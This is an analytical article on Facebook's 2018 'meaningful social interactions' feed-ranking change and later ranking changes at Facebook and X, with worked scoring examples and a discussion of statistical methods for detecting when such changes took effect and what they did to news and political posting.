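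A "significant" comment needed at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Shares and messages could also qualify by including a photo or video. A hostile comment such as "You have no idea what you're talking about" was long enough to qualify, while "Happy birthday!" was too short. Every reaction emoji earned five points, so an angry face counted as much as a heart. Before the launch, one employee asked on an internal message board whether the scoring would favour controversial posts, and colleagues answered that it might.

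Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. According to Just Security's summary of Haugen's complaint to the US financial regulator, MSI included any interaction in which one user acted on something from another, such as a reply to someone's comment on a public post. So a news article could earn points when strangers argued in its comments, although each reply earned fewer points than a reply between friends.

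For an invented example, take a friend's holiday photo with 100 likes and 2 significant comments, and a dispute about a local school with 20 likes, 10 reactions and 10 significant comments. Suppose that interactions between friends count in full:

photo = 100 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 160

dispute = 20 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 370

If the dispute is in a group, it scores 370 × 0.5 = 185 and still ranks above the photo, but if it is among strangers, it scores 370 × 0.3 = 111 and ranks below it. If Facebook had counted each action once, the photo would have ranked higher, with a score of 102 to the dispute's 40.

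Comments supply 300 of the dispute's 370 points, so the result depends mostly on how many people comment. The discount for strangers gives friends an advantage, but an argument with enough comments can overcome it. Each further significant comment between strangers adds nine points. Six more, which might arrive in a minute on a public page with a large audience, would raise the dispute from 111 to 165, ahead of the photo.

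### Measuring success and ordering the feed

The totals in the example describe what has already happened, and Facebook used such totals to judge its own work. A new version of the feed was a success by this measure if users who got it generated more MSI than users who didn't. Axios described the January announcement as a change in the measure of success, from time spent to engagement such as comments.

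Facebook ordered each person's feed by weighting the actions it predicted that person would take, not the totals a post had already received. Someone who never joins arguments might therefore still see a photo above a post that had drawn a long argument.

The real ranking score included more than these points, so outsiders can't rebuild a 2018 feed from the table. For instance, *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that until January 2021 Facebook weighted live video up to 600 times more heavily than other kinds of post. It also notes that points had no upper limit, so a penalty did little to hold back posts with extremely high scores.

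MSI's role as a measure of success may have mattered as much as its role in ranking. Staff had put the metric together in a hurry, but Facebook was still using it to judge other changes more than two years later. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, gave Zuckerberg several proposals for reducing harm. By her account, he was open to testing one but said that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

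The metric also counted interactions that few people would call meaningful. Cameron and colleagues list a later internal note on filtering "engagement-bait, bullying, and excessive comments" out of the metric, which implies that all three had counted toward Facebook's measure of success.

### Downstream MSI

Facebook also ranked posts by what other people were likely to do if the viewer reshared them. Staff called this part of the score downstream MSI. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a post became more likely to appear in someone's feed if Facebook's system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still lists a similar prediction on its website: how likely your friends are to comment on a post if you share it.

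In simplified form, the value of showing a post to one viewer is:

value = points expected from the viewer + P(viewer reshares) × points expected from the chain

Suppose a recipe and a political accusation are each worth 0.2 points from the viewer directly, and the viewer has a 1% chance of resharing either one. If reshared, the recipe would earn 10 points from the viewer's friends and spread no further. The accusation would also earn 10 points from those friends, but it would keep spreading and earn 100 points in all. The recipe scores 0.2 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.3 and the accusation scores 0.2 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.2, so the accusation ranks far higher even though this viewer is no more interested in it.

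Chains can produce such large differences because they compound. If each reshare earns m points and leads on average to r further reshares, with r below 1, the expected total is:

m + m × r + m × r² + … = m ÷ (1 − r)

With m at 10, a post that nobody passes on (r = 0) gets 10 points. The chain gets 50 points at r = 0.8 and 100 at r = 0.9, so a small increase in people's readiness to pass a post on can double its downstream value. Facebook predicted this value with a trained model, which needn't have followed the formula closely, but any accurate prediction would have to reflect the compounding.

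Downstream MSI made sense for a company trying to maximise total interactions, since a post that starts a long chain of reshares produces more of them. But it fitted the announced purpose poorly, because after a few reshares the people commenting may be strangers to both the original author and the viewer whose feed started the chain.

The change also favoured reshares, which Facebook's researchers already distrusted. Internal memos described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Industry research reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues includes a 2019 Facebook finding that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. The link was especially strong for posts with long reshare chains or high predicted downstream engagement. These correlations don't show how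 much low-quality content the 2018 change added.

An undated internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, comes closer to a causal test. It announces a month-long trial of three changes in countries at risk of violence, including the removal of the "Downstream Share MSI" model for all content, with 1% of users in each condition and 1% in a control group. The note says that removing the model for political and health content already had "proven effects on misinformation", but gives no figures. Facebook removed the downstream component for political and health posts in spring 2020. According to Just Security, Haugen's complaint cites an internal projection that removing "the MSI model" would cut misinformation by 30 to 50%, but Just Security's summary doesn't make clear whether the projection covers all content or only some topics.

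### Engagement rose, but reports differ on time spent

Hagey and Horwitz report that, in tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed what they call the "free fall" in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz quotes a research note of 6 November 2019 that looks back over 2018 and describes MSI as "beneficial for most metrics". According to that note, daily users, revenue, interactions between users and time spent looking at News Feeds all rose.

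The two accounts of comments and other interactions may be consistent, because a ranking change can raise comments compared with a control group even if comments overall keep falling, but more slowly than they would have otherwise. The disagreement about time is harder to resolve. The August tests concern time on the platform and the 2019 note concerns time in the News Feed, so people could have spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook. Time may also have recovered later in 2018, after Facebook adjusted the ranking.

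Fortune (2018) reported on 31 January that changes to the News Feed had reduced time on Facebook by roughly 5%. Most of that fall probably came from changes made before the January launch, although it is sometimes attributed to the launch itself. Facebook had announced the launch only 20 days earlier, and Mosseri had said that the updates would take a few months.

Facebook adjusted the ranking later in 2018. In April, it found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used the app daily on Android phones. Staff concluded that they could make up the loss by giving MSI less influence and recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of MSI plus video, as described in the 2019 note. There, it was bringing back some of the content that it had blamed in January for passive consumption.

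In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to Facebook, and that improving the ranking of public content would work better. Facebook may have kept the earlier gains but already found most of the posts that could bring people back by prompting interaction, so that optimising further for MSI achieved little.

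These results do not show that interactions became more meaningful. According to one internal memo, users considered content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, and it was also more trustworthy. This supports the part of the change that favoured friends. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined, and publishers and political parties soon complained that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz report a recovery in original posts, which was one of Facebook's main aims.

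### Facebook's defence

Zuckerberg had called MSI a "major change", but a Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that it was not a "sea change" because the company had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. Mosseri's announcement confirms that earlier use. But the same inputs can produce a very different feed under different weights, as the photo and the dispute show. The press reports give only the new weights, so outsiders can't compare the two rankings, and the change in what people saw is much less clear than the change in the company's goal.

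Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, gave Hagey and Horwitz a more candid defence. He said that any optimisation will get "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. Ranking by clicks or watch time gets exploited too. But his argument is a less persuasive defence of this formula, since staff on that team proposed fixes and Zuckerberg resisted some of them because they might reduce engagement.

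"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in the company's broader reply about politics, quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The spokesperson also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In another statement, included in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, Facebook's Lena Pietsch added that polarization was decreasing in some countries where internet and Facebook use had increased.

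These points count against blaming Facebook for political division as a whole, but they have little bearing on whether the 2018 change made division worse. A trend that began in the 1980s can still speed up in 2018, and a ranking change can increase division in a country even if other factors reduce it overall. The useful comparison is between what happened and what would have happened under the old ranking.

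The spokesperson also said that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative. Even if that is right, it supports the goal of encouraging such engagement but not the formula Facebook used to measure it, which also gave points to quarrels between strangers.

Nick Clegg, then in charge of Facebook's global affairs, replied to the Journal's whole series of articles in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He accused the Journal of quoting selectively and said that the drawbacks of a proposed fix may outweigh its benefits. Both are fair concerns about leaked memos, which often record one employee's opinion. But his reply doesn't mention MSI or provide data against which to check the Journal's account.

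By 2023, the company could cite experiments. Clegg (2023), in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, wrote that four new papers on the 2020 US election added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms don't "alone" cause harmful affective polarization (hostility towards the other political side combined with warmth towards one's own). A ranking change could still increase hostility in combination with an election campaign, partisan media or parties that adapt their posts to the change.

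## Are ranking changes really released in steps?

YouTube's move to watch time and Facebook's launch of MSI are the standard examples of a ranking change partly because both came with a new goal, an announcement and a rough date. Most changes to a feed have none of these. Companies adjust weights and retrain models all the time, and they often release a change to some users or countries months before others. Even these two changes came in parts. YouTube took seven months to extend watch time to search, and Facebook was still revising MSI's point values in 2020.

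### Small launches, staged roll-outs and country settings

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, counted 399 announcements of changes by Facebook and its parent company between January 2016 and February 2025. That is about one every eight days, not including changes the company didn't announce.

A company can also take years to roll out a single policy. Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would show people less news and political content, and began testing this on some users. It expanded the tests that August, extended the policy to more users in May 2022 and applied it worldwide by July. In April 2023 it also stopped showing several political posts in a row. Someone in an early test group might have noticed a sudden change in 2021, while someone elsewhere might not have noticed any change until summer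 2022.

Settings also differ between countries. When Facebook mixed MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries in 2018, it in effect ran two ranking policies at once, and a worldwide average would have blended them. Comparing the 11 countries with the rest could help researchers, but Metz doesn't list them.

Facebook changed the points in several stages. An angry reaction was worth five points at the MSI launch. According to Metz, Facebook had cut it to 1.5 by September 2020 and planned to cut it to zero around 1 October. Staff had considered 0.5 instead, and asked the communications team which number would be easier to defend in public. The same update was to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

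A model that keeps learning from users' behaviour can suddenly change one person's feed even without a launch. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a user who liked a picture of a penguin on X and reported that the feed instantly became 80% penguin posts.

### What X changed between 2023 and 2026

X is the best recent case because its owner, Elon Musk, and its head of product until this summer, Nikita Bier, discussed changes in public, and the company has published much of its code.

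| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The ranked "For You" feed becomes the default view | The product around the ranking |
| February 2023 | Reported boost for Musk's own posts | The score of one account |
| March 2023 | Twitter publishes its code | Nothing in the ranking itself |
| January 2026 | New code shows a Grok-based model ranking posts | The model |
| July 2026 | More visibility for posts by mutual followers | The weights, and the data they use |
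| October 2026 | Musk describes new predictions of reading time | The model, and perhaps the weights |

X did not clearly stop ranking posts by engagement in any of these changes. The most abrupt was probably the boost to Musk's posts in February 2023. During the Super Bowl, his post supporting the Philadelphia Eagles did worse than a similar one by President Joe Biden. Musk then reportedly had about 80 engineers increase the reach of his posts, according to the Australian media researchers Graham and Andrejevic (2024).

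*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) compared view counts on Musk's posts with their level in the first week of February. From 13 to 16 February, the running average reached four standard deviations above that level, while Biden's posts showed no such rise. Musk's posts also got more likes and replies, but viewers were no more likely to interact with them. A ranking boost should produce this pattern, because it shows posts to more people without making them more interesting. One week is a short baseline, but Milli and colleagues, who were collecting Twitter feeds that month for their audit, also found that the ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. Musk denied the boost.

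The move to Grok, the language model built by Musk's company xAI, is much harder to date. TBPN Digest's *X overhauls recommendation algorithm* (2025) reported on 17 October that Musk had promised to replace the entire recommendation system within four to six weeks with one in which Grok would read every post and video. Ten days later Musk was promising to fix a serious bug in the For You feed, according to LatestLY's *X 'For You' Algorithm Affected by Significant Bug* (2025). Someone comparing September with November could therefore have mistaken the bug's effects for those of the new system.

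The code followed in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Musk also committed X to monthly releases with notes for developers. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes the old system as built up over a decade from hundreds of hand-made features. The new one relies on a single transformer, and xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation published with the code, states that the company removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb. Yet the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, the same kind of objective X used before.

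thezvi dates the release of Phoenix, the new ranking model, to around 1 April, more than five months after Musk's promise. Meanwhile X had also begun to rank the Following feed with Grok, and Social Media Today reported that the latest version of the app switched this on for everyone. Outsiders can't tell on which day any particular user's feed changed. Nor did the people in charge agree about the result. Bier said that new users were spending more time on X, while Musk responded to critics of the code with "Yes, the algorithm sucks", as Social Media Today also reported.

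In June 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that X felt more aggressive than ever, and both Musk and Bier replied that the algorithm needed rethinking (Roboin, *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm*, 2026). On 13 July, Bier announced a "small tweak" that would show people's posts more often to their mutuals (people they follow who also follow them). Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him explaining that data about mutuals had been missing from the algorithm, which had made the replies feel like a battleground with strangers.

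This is probably the change that Bier later credited with the large fall in ragebait, which would be a surprisingly large effect for a small tweak. Accounts that thezvi followed supplied 27% of the posts in his For You feed in April and 37% of the first 300 posts in July, after the tweak. Other users described feeds made up almost entirely of mutuals.

The difference of ten percentage points comes from one user's feed, counted twice, three months apart, so it could reflect either a jump in July or a steady climb since April. Three other users did the same count in February and got 5%, 11% and 16%, but their results don't show which happened because they come from different feeds.

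The October 2026 reports of a change to X's algorithm were less definite than their headlines. Tom's Guide published *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* on 20 October. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict how long people would view a post and whether they would read it to the end. X had not explained how it would roll out the change or how much weight the new predictions would have relative to likes and replies. The change would be an ordinary improvement to the model if that weight were small, but would resemble YouTube's 2012 switch if it were large.

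Published code doesn't show when a ranking change took effect, because a feature can sit in the code before anyone turns it on. In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies but left them switched off. Mick infers from the December release that X now checks these labels on the top 200 candidates for each feed, and that a labelled post should lose its points for predicted replies. But the last switch is missing from the public code, so he is only guessing that the penalty is live. Another rule, a 70% cut for some posts by strangers, is in the code but switched off.

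### Telling a step from a trend

The simplest test compares the average before a date with the average after it. This fails whenever the outcome was already rising or falling. An interrupted time series deals with the problem by fitting the existing trend as well:

outcome = a + b × week + c × after + d × after × weeks since the change

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the trend before the change, c is the sudden jump that a step would produce, and d is any change in the slope.

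Analysts often don't know the date of a change. A change-point test tries many possible dates and keeps those where splitting the series most improves the fit. One old version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running total of each observation minus the overall average. The total falls while the values are below average and rises once they are above it, so its lowest point marks the likely date of an increase.

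Two invented series give the average number of comments on a page's posts. One rises by two every week, and the other jumps by eight after week 4.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Its running total | −7 | −12 | −15 | −16 | −15 | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| Sudden jump | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
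| Its running total | −4 | −8 | −12 | −16 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

The before-and-after comparison gives an increase of eight in both cases (103 to 111, and 100 to 108). The CUSUM reaches the same low of −16 in the same week in both, so on its own it would put a break in the middle of the steady rise. The interrupted time series identifies both correctly, with b = 2 and c = 0 for the steady rise, and b = 0 and c = 8 for the jump.

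A chart of average comments per post may not show a sudden change in ranking if the company releases it gradually. Suppose a new ranking adds eight comments per post for everyone who has it, and the company gives it to another quarter of users each week from week 5. The average then rises from 100 to 102, 104, 106 and 108, even though each user's ranking changed all at once.

Searching for the date of a change also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst tests 20 independent dates in a series with no break, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Good change-point methods correct for this search, but an ordinary test run on the most dramatic week in a chart does not.

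None of these methods can distinguish a ranking change from a news event in the same week. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group, but this works only if the event would have affected both groups equally.

### The July 2024 break on X

The best-known attempt to detect an unannounced change on X shows how important that condition is. On 13 July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic compared Musk's posts from 1 January to 25 October with those of other prominent political accounts, including Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

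According to Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, the researchers used CUSUM to find when engagement with Musk's posts shifted from its past level, and the date matched the endorsement. They then used difference-in-differences to compare his increase with everyone else's.

| Increase after 13 July | Musk | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% |
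| Likes | 186% | 130% |

Musk's posts gained an estimated 6.4 million views beyond the rise on the other accounts. A further analysis of 56,184 posts compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones and found a break on 14 July. The Republican-leaning accounts gained about 950,000 more views, but retweets did not differ significantly between the two groups.

News events are the obvious alternative explanation. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blogger's review, points out that the paper never mentions the assassination attempt, although the researchers' article for the public does. The Republican convention opened two days later, and Biden left the race on 21 July. These events would draw people to political posts under any ranking. The comparison accounts remove the part of this effect that all the accounts shared,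 but Musk had just made himself part of the news, and most of the others had not. Pixel Envy also objects that the five Democrats are politicians, while the Republicans are commentators and Donald Trump Jr.

The table allows a rough check, because a boost to reach should raise views without raising likes per view, as in February 2023. In July 2024 likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk (2.86 ÷ 2.38) and by about 46% for the others (2.30 ÷ 1.57). People had become more likely to react to what they saw, which suggests that the news was the cause. But relative to the other accounts, Musk's views grew by about 52% (2.38 ÷ 1.57) and his likes by only 24% (2.86 ÷ 2.30). Either a boost for Musk or curious strangers looking him up after the endorsement would produce this pattern.

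So the news probably caused much of the general surge, and an additional boost for Musk is possible but unproven. The size of his jump may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same figures to find the date and to measure the jump. X's public code can't settle the question, because the company had not updated it since July 2023, according to Pixel Envy. Graham and Andrejevic accept that nobody can know the cause without access to the company's systems. A later field experiment on X's feed avoided the problem of news breaking at the same time by assigning users to feeds at random.

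### Breaks in Facebook's news figures

Talaga and colleagues analysed far more data, 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations over nine years, and used reactions per post as a proxy for visibility. They estimated the dates of changes with a change-point method because Facebook's announced dates may not match the actual releases and users may take time to adapt. They found 11 breaks.

Matching these breaks to causes is the weak part of the study. The most likely date for the break near the MSI launch is 19 March 2018, and the whole range of plausible dates falls after the January announcement, which fits Mosseri's warning that the updates would take months. But the breaks in July 2021 and April 2022 came about five or six weeks before the announcements that the researchers pair with them. Early tests could explain this, and so could something else. The researchers also pair a break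 in April 2020 with the presidential election seven months later, when the pandemic is surely a better candidate. Facebook announced changes so often that a ten-week range of plausible dates will contain about eight announcements.

The comparison with non-news pages is more convincing. Talaga and colleagues also followed 21 of these, including Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Before 2021, reactions to the two groups moved roughly in parallel. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news pages fell by 78% while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. The news organisations had not cut back on posting, and visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable.

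The decline came in stages. The average news post got 2,397 reactions in the year to March 2021, then 1,793 by late 2021, 1,185 from April 2022, 845 from autumn 2022 and 520 from June 2023. Only the drops in April 2022 and June 2023 were individually statistically significant. Starting from the year to March 2021 somewhat exaggerates the total decline, because that year included an election and the pandemic. Compared with the average of 1,551 over the two years before it, reactions fell by 66%.

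Around the MSI launch, by contrast, reactions fell by 21%, from 1,963 to 1,551, and the study does not list that drop among its significant ones. So the gradual policy of 2021 to 2023 had a much larger effect on these news pages than MSI did in 2018. These figures don't cover posts by friends, which MSI was supposed to promote.

The date of a break reveals little, because breaks at similar dates can mark opposite changes in engagement. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, used monthly figures for links to 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. They fitted a chain of straight lines to each measure of engagement and estimated from the data where the lines should bend. The bends cluster around early 2018 and early 2020, close to two of the breaks that Talaga and colleagues found. Engagement with news links rose after the 2018 bend and fell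 after the 2020 one, whereas Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news organisations' posts fell after March 2018 and rose after April 2020.

Both studies can be right, because one counts engagement with news links across Facebook and the other counts reactions to posts on the outlets' own pages. A ranking that favoured friends over pages could increase the first and reduce the second. For the 2020 ranking change, Fraxanet and colleagues chose March as the most likely month but could not rule out February or April. Lockdowns began in the same weeks, and monthly data can't separate the effects of the two. The bends also appear in links to sites outside the study's news list, so something broader than a change in the treatment of news may have caused them.

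### The changes outsiders never see

Outsiders mostly study the changes that companies announced or employees leaked. These tend to have a clear goal and a date, which make for a better blog post or news story. YouTube's tiny gains in valued watch time are public only because its engineers wrote a paper.

In a hypothetical example, a platform announces one change during a year, which raises the share of angry posts in the feed by 10%. It also makes 50 unannounced changes that each raise the share by 0.5%. Together, the small changes raise it by 28% (1.005⁵⁰ = 1.28), nearly three times as much as the announced one. An outsider who compares the start and end of the year, and knows only about the announced change, will attribute the whole increase to it. In reality, some of the small changes would cancel each other out, and no platform has published the figures needed to work out how many.

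The public record omits some abrupt ranking changes as well as gradual drift. If X did boost Musk's posts in 2023, that was an abrupt change the company never announced, and there may be others that no one has noticed. Drift is probably the bigger omission, since users are more likely to notice a large jump and complain about it. Change-point tests add to this bias because they look for abrupt breaks, and a hundred small launches in the same direction may not produce a detectable break on any single date.

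A better record would list every launch with its date, the share of users who received it and its measured effect on the feed. Platforms that run A/B tests already have most of this information. X's public code comes closest to making it available, but it lacks some of the switches that turn features on or off.

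## Did publishers and political parties change what they posted?

By April 2019, Facebook's own researchers believed that the 2018 change had caused a supply response, in which publishers and political parties wrote angrier posts because the ranking rewarded such posts. They believed this largely because publishers and parties had repeatedly told them it was happening.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

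In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. His main example, according to Hagey and Horwitz, was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble getting an audience for its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

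Facebook's researchers heard much the same from politicians. In April 2019, after a trip to the European Union, two of the researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. The team blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". According to Metz, they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning", and parties in several countries said that engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically. Some parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

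This testimony is good evidence that the people who ran these accounts believed the rewards had changed. They had good reason to watch their numbers closely, and a party gains little by admitting that most of its posts are attacks. However, blaming Facebook does help a party excuse attacks it may have wanted to make anyway. Peretti also had a motive to criticize the new ranking, whatever it rewarded, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months.

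The Polish figure is an estimate, and the researchers didn't name the party, so outsiders can't check it. The evidence is also subject to selection bias, because a party that had become more positive in 2018 would have had no reason to complain to Facebook.

Traffic figures from the data firm Comscore fit Peretti's account poorly. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% of its traffic over the same period, far more than BuzzFeed or ABC News, which lost 12%. Partisan sites should have gained readers if the ranking had consistently rewarded division. The totals include visits that didn't come from Facebook, and Breitbart may have lost readers for other reasons. Still, the figures suggest that in the first few months the general demotion of publishers mattered more than any bonus for divisiveness.

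### Counting the parties' posts

Dominik Batorski, founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, compared the Polish complaints with the major parties' public posts for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) also carried. He found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. So the kind of post that spread does seem to have changed as the parties described.

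The parties' behaviour matched the complaints less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, more than two years before MSI. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. This doesn't refute the unnamed party's estimate, because that party may be neither of these two. Batorski also counted only official pages, and parties can post their nastier messages on unofficial ones. He noted that Law and Justice's campaign rhetoric against LGBT "ideology" didn't appear on its main account.

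Civic Platform's history suggests that losing office, rather than a ranking change, may make parties turn negative. The Pew Research Center found this pattern among American legislators. The share of Democrats' Facebook posts that opposed Donald Trump or the Republicans peaked at 33% in March 2017, two months after Trump's inauguration and ten months before the MSI launch. It fell to 24% by the end of the year. Republicans had averaged 12% in the last two years of Barack Obama's presidency. If a party lost an election at about the time of a ranking change, comparing its posts before and after would not separate the two effects.

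The Spanish evidence has a similar flaw. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that the percentage of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% in 15 months. But those 15 months began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have made Spanish politics angrier regardless of how posts were ranked.

The tone of political posts can also change because new parties arrive. Confederation, a far-right Polish coalition formed in late 2018, soon had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, though it held only 11 seats in parliament. Its head of social media called Facebook's ranking a "hate algorithm" and thought the party did well because it was good at emotional messages. As parties like this post more and gain followers, the average political post gets angrier even if the older parties don't change their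 style.

### Who gained from the new rewards?

A Facebook researcher tested part of Peretti's complaint in November 2018, in a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. After looking at 13 other popular publishers and websites, the researcher concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed, and warned that while some publishers would do the right thing, others would maximise profits at the expense of their audience's well-being.

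The memo shows that negative comments went with more clicks, but it is weak evidence about MSI. The analysis covered a single month, so it can't show whether the pattern was new. An article about race may attract both clicks and angry comments because of its subject, without either causing the other. Clicks also weren't listed among the actions that earned MSI points. The warning about publishers was only a prediction of what they would do.

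The most striking figures on who gained are for local parties in the United States. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) studied the pages of more than a thousand of these parties in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*. For *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, Kissell (2022) interviewed two of the researchers, who said how many times people shared the parties' posts.

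| January to June | Republican parties | Democratic parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 150,862 | 222,297 |
| 2019 | 1,684,586 | 800,659 |

Shares of Democratic posts more than tripled, while shares of Republican posts grew elevenfold. Republican posts went from about two thirds as many total shares as Democratic posts to just over twice as many, even though the Democratic parties posted more often in 2019.

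A change-point model dated the shift to autumn 2018. The researchers found no such jump on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). This makes it less likely that local Republicans had simply begun to write more appealing posts. It doesn't rule out a political cause, because the two platforms have different users and the same news may have energised one platform's users more than the other's.

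The date of the change doesn't fit well with the MSI launch as its cause. Democratic posts still had a comfortable lead in the first half of 2018, when Facebook had already announced the new ranking and was introducing it. A delayed effect is possible, because Facebook kept adjusting the ranking that year and parties may have needed months to learn what worked. But the midterm elections took place the same autumn as the change and could also explain it. Reuning acknowledged that nobody could say what caused the change without seeing the algorithm.

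Meta called a ranking effect "implausible". It argued that MSI had reduced the amount of public content, including posts by parties, and that a divisive election was a better explanation. The first argument is weak, since a ranking can demote public posts in general and still favour some of them over others. The election explanation is harder to dismiss. Local Republicans may have had a new reason to post on Facebook, but Reuning and colleagues measured how people responded to posts, not what the posts contained, so the study can't show that local Republicans changed what they wrote.

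Fraxanet and colleagues gave each news site one fixed score for political leaning and another for reliability, then tracked which sites liberals and conservatives clicked on. The average leaning of the sites conservatives visited had been moving closer to that of the sites liberals visited. The gap widened moderately around the upturn in engagement in early 2018, then narrowed again until 2020. Low-quality sites' share of clicks fell suddenly in March 2018, when a group of very poorly rated sites dropped out of the figures, but it soon recovered.

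Fraxanet and colleagues suggest an explanation based on who comments. For the amount of news they see, users at either political extreme comment more and leave more angry reactions than moderates. A formula that gives many points for comments will therefore promote the news these users read. More people then see it and comment on it, which promotes it further.

The researchers acknowledge that events in early 2020 fit this account poorly. Engagement with news fell and Facebook reportedly reduced the weight on reshares, yet the gap between liberals and conservatives widened much more than in 2018, and low-quality sites gained again. They suggest this could be because cutting the weight on reshares made comments relatively more important, but the pandemic began at the same time. A small group of very active users may also have driven the totals.

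The study can detect clicks moving from one publisher to another, but not changes in what publishers produce, because each site keeps the same scores for all four years. A newspaper that began writing angrier headlines in 2018 would look unchanged.

### More politics, or less of everything else?

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) examined posts from the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. The researchers recruited the users through an online survey company, and each user donated a list of those pages and groups. The researchers then took a random tenth of the 251,220 listed pages and groups and collected 193 million posts from about 17,000 of them, dating from January 2012 to July 2023. A language model labelled the English and Spanish posts as political or not, after its labels matched the researchers'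 on 97% of a test set of 500. Once the researchers had weighted the sample to resemble the population, political posts made up about 18% of those available to users from the pages and groups they followed.

To estimate the effect of a ranking change, Zaman and colleagues used a Bayesian structural time-series model. It learns from the period before the change how the political share of posts usually behaves, including its trend, its weekly and yearly cycles, and its relation to other series such as overall activity. It then forecasts what would have happened without the change. The forecast is a range of possible paths, which gives a margin of error. The effect is the gap between reality and the forecast:

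effect = (observed total − forecast total) ÷ forecast total

In the first year after January 2018, the political share was 15.5% above the forecast, and over four years it was 22.1% above. The number of political posts stayed within 1% of its forecast throughout. There was an increase in all demographic groups. The largest, 40.6%, was among users aged 18 to 24, but the study recruited too few people of that age for this figure to be very reliable.

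These changes are relative, so a 15.5% increase raises a political share of 18% to 20.8%. Suppose the forecast is for 100 posts, 18 of them political. If the number of political posts is still 18, a 20.8% share means the total has fallen to about 87, and the number of other posts has fallen from 82 to 69, or by 16%. On these figures, the political share rose because pages posted less about other subjects rather than more about politics.

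The results looked quite different after an earlier change, in June 2016, when Facebook began to favour posts by friends and family. The number of political posts was 4.2% above the forecast in the following year, but their share did not change significantly for two years. The share then rose, and was up to 9.1% above the forecast when measured over four years.

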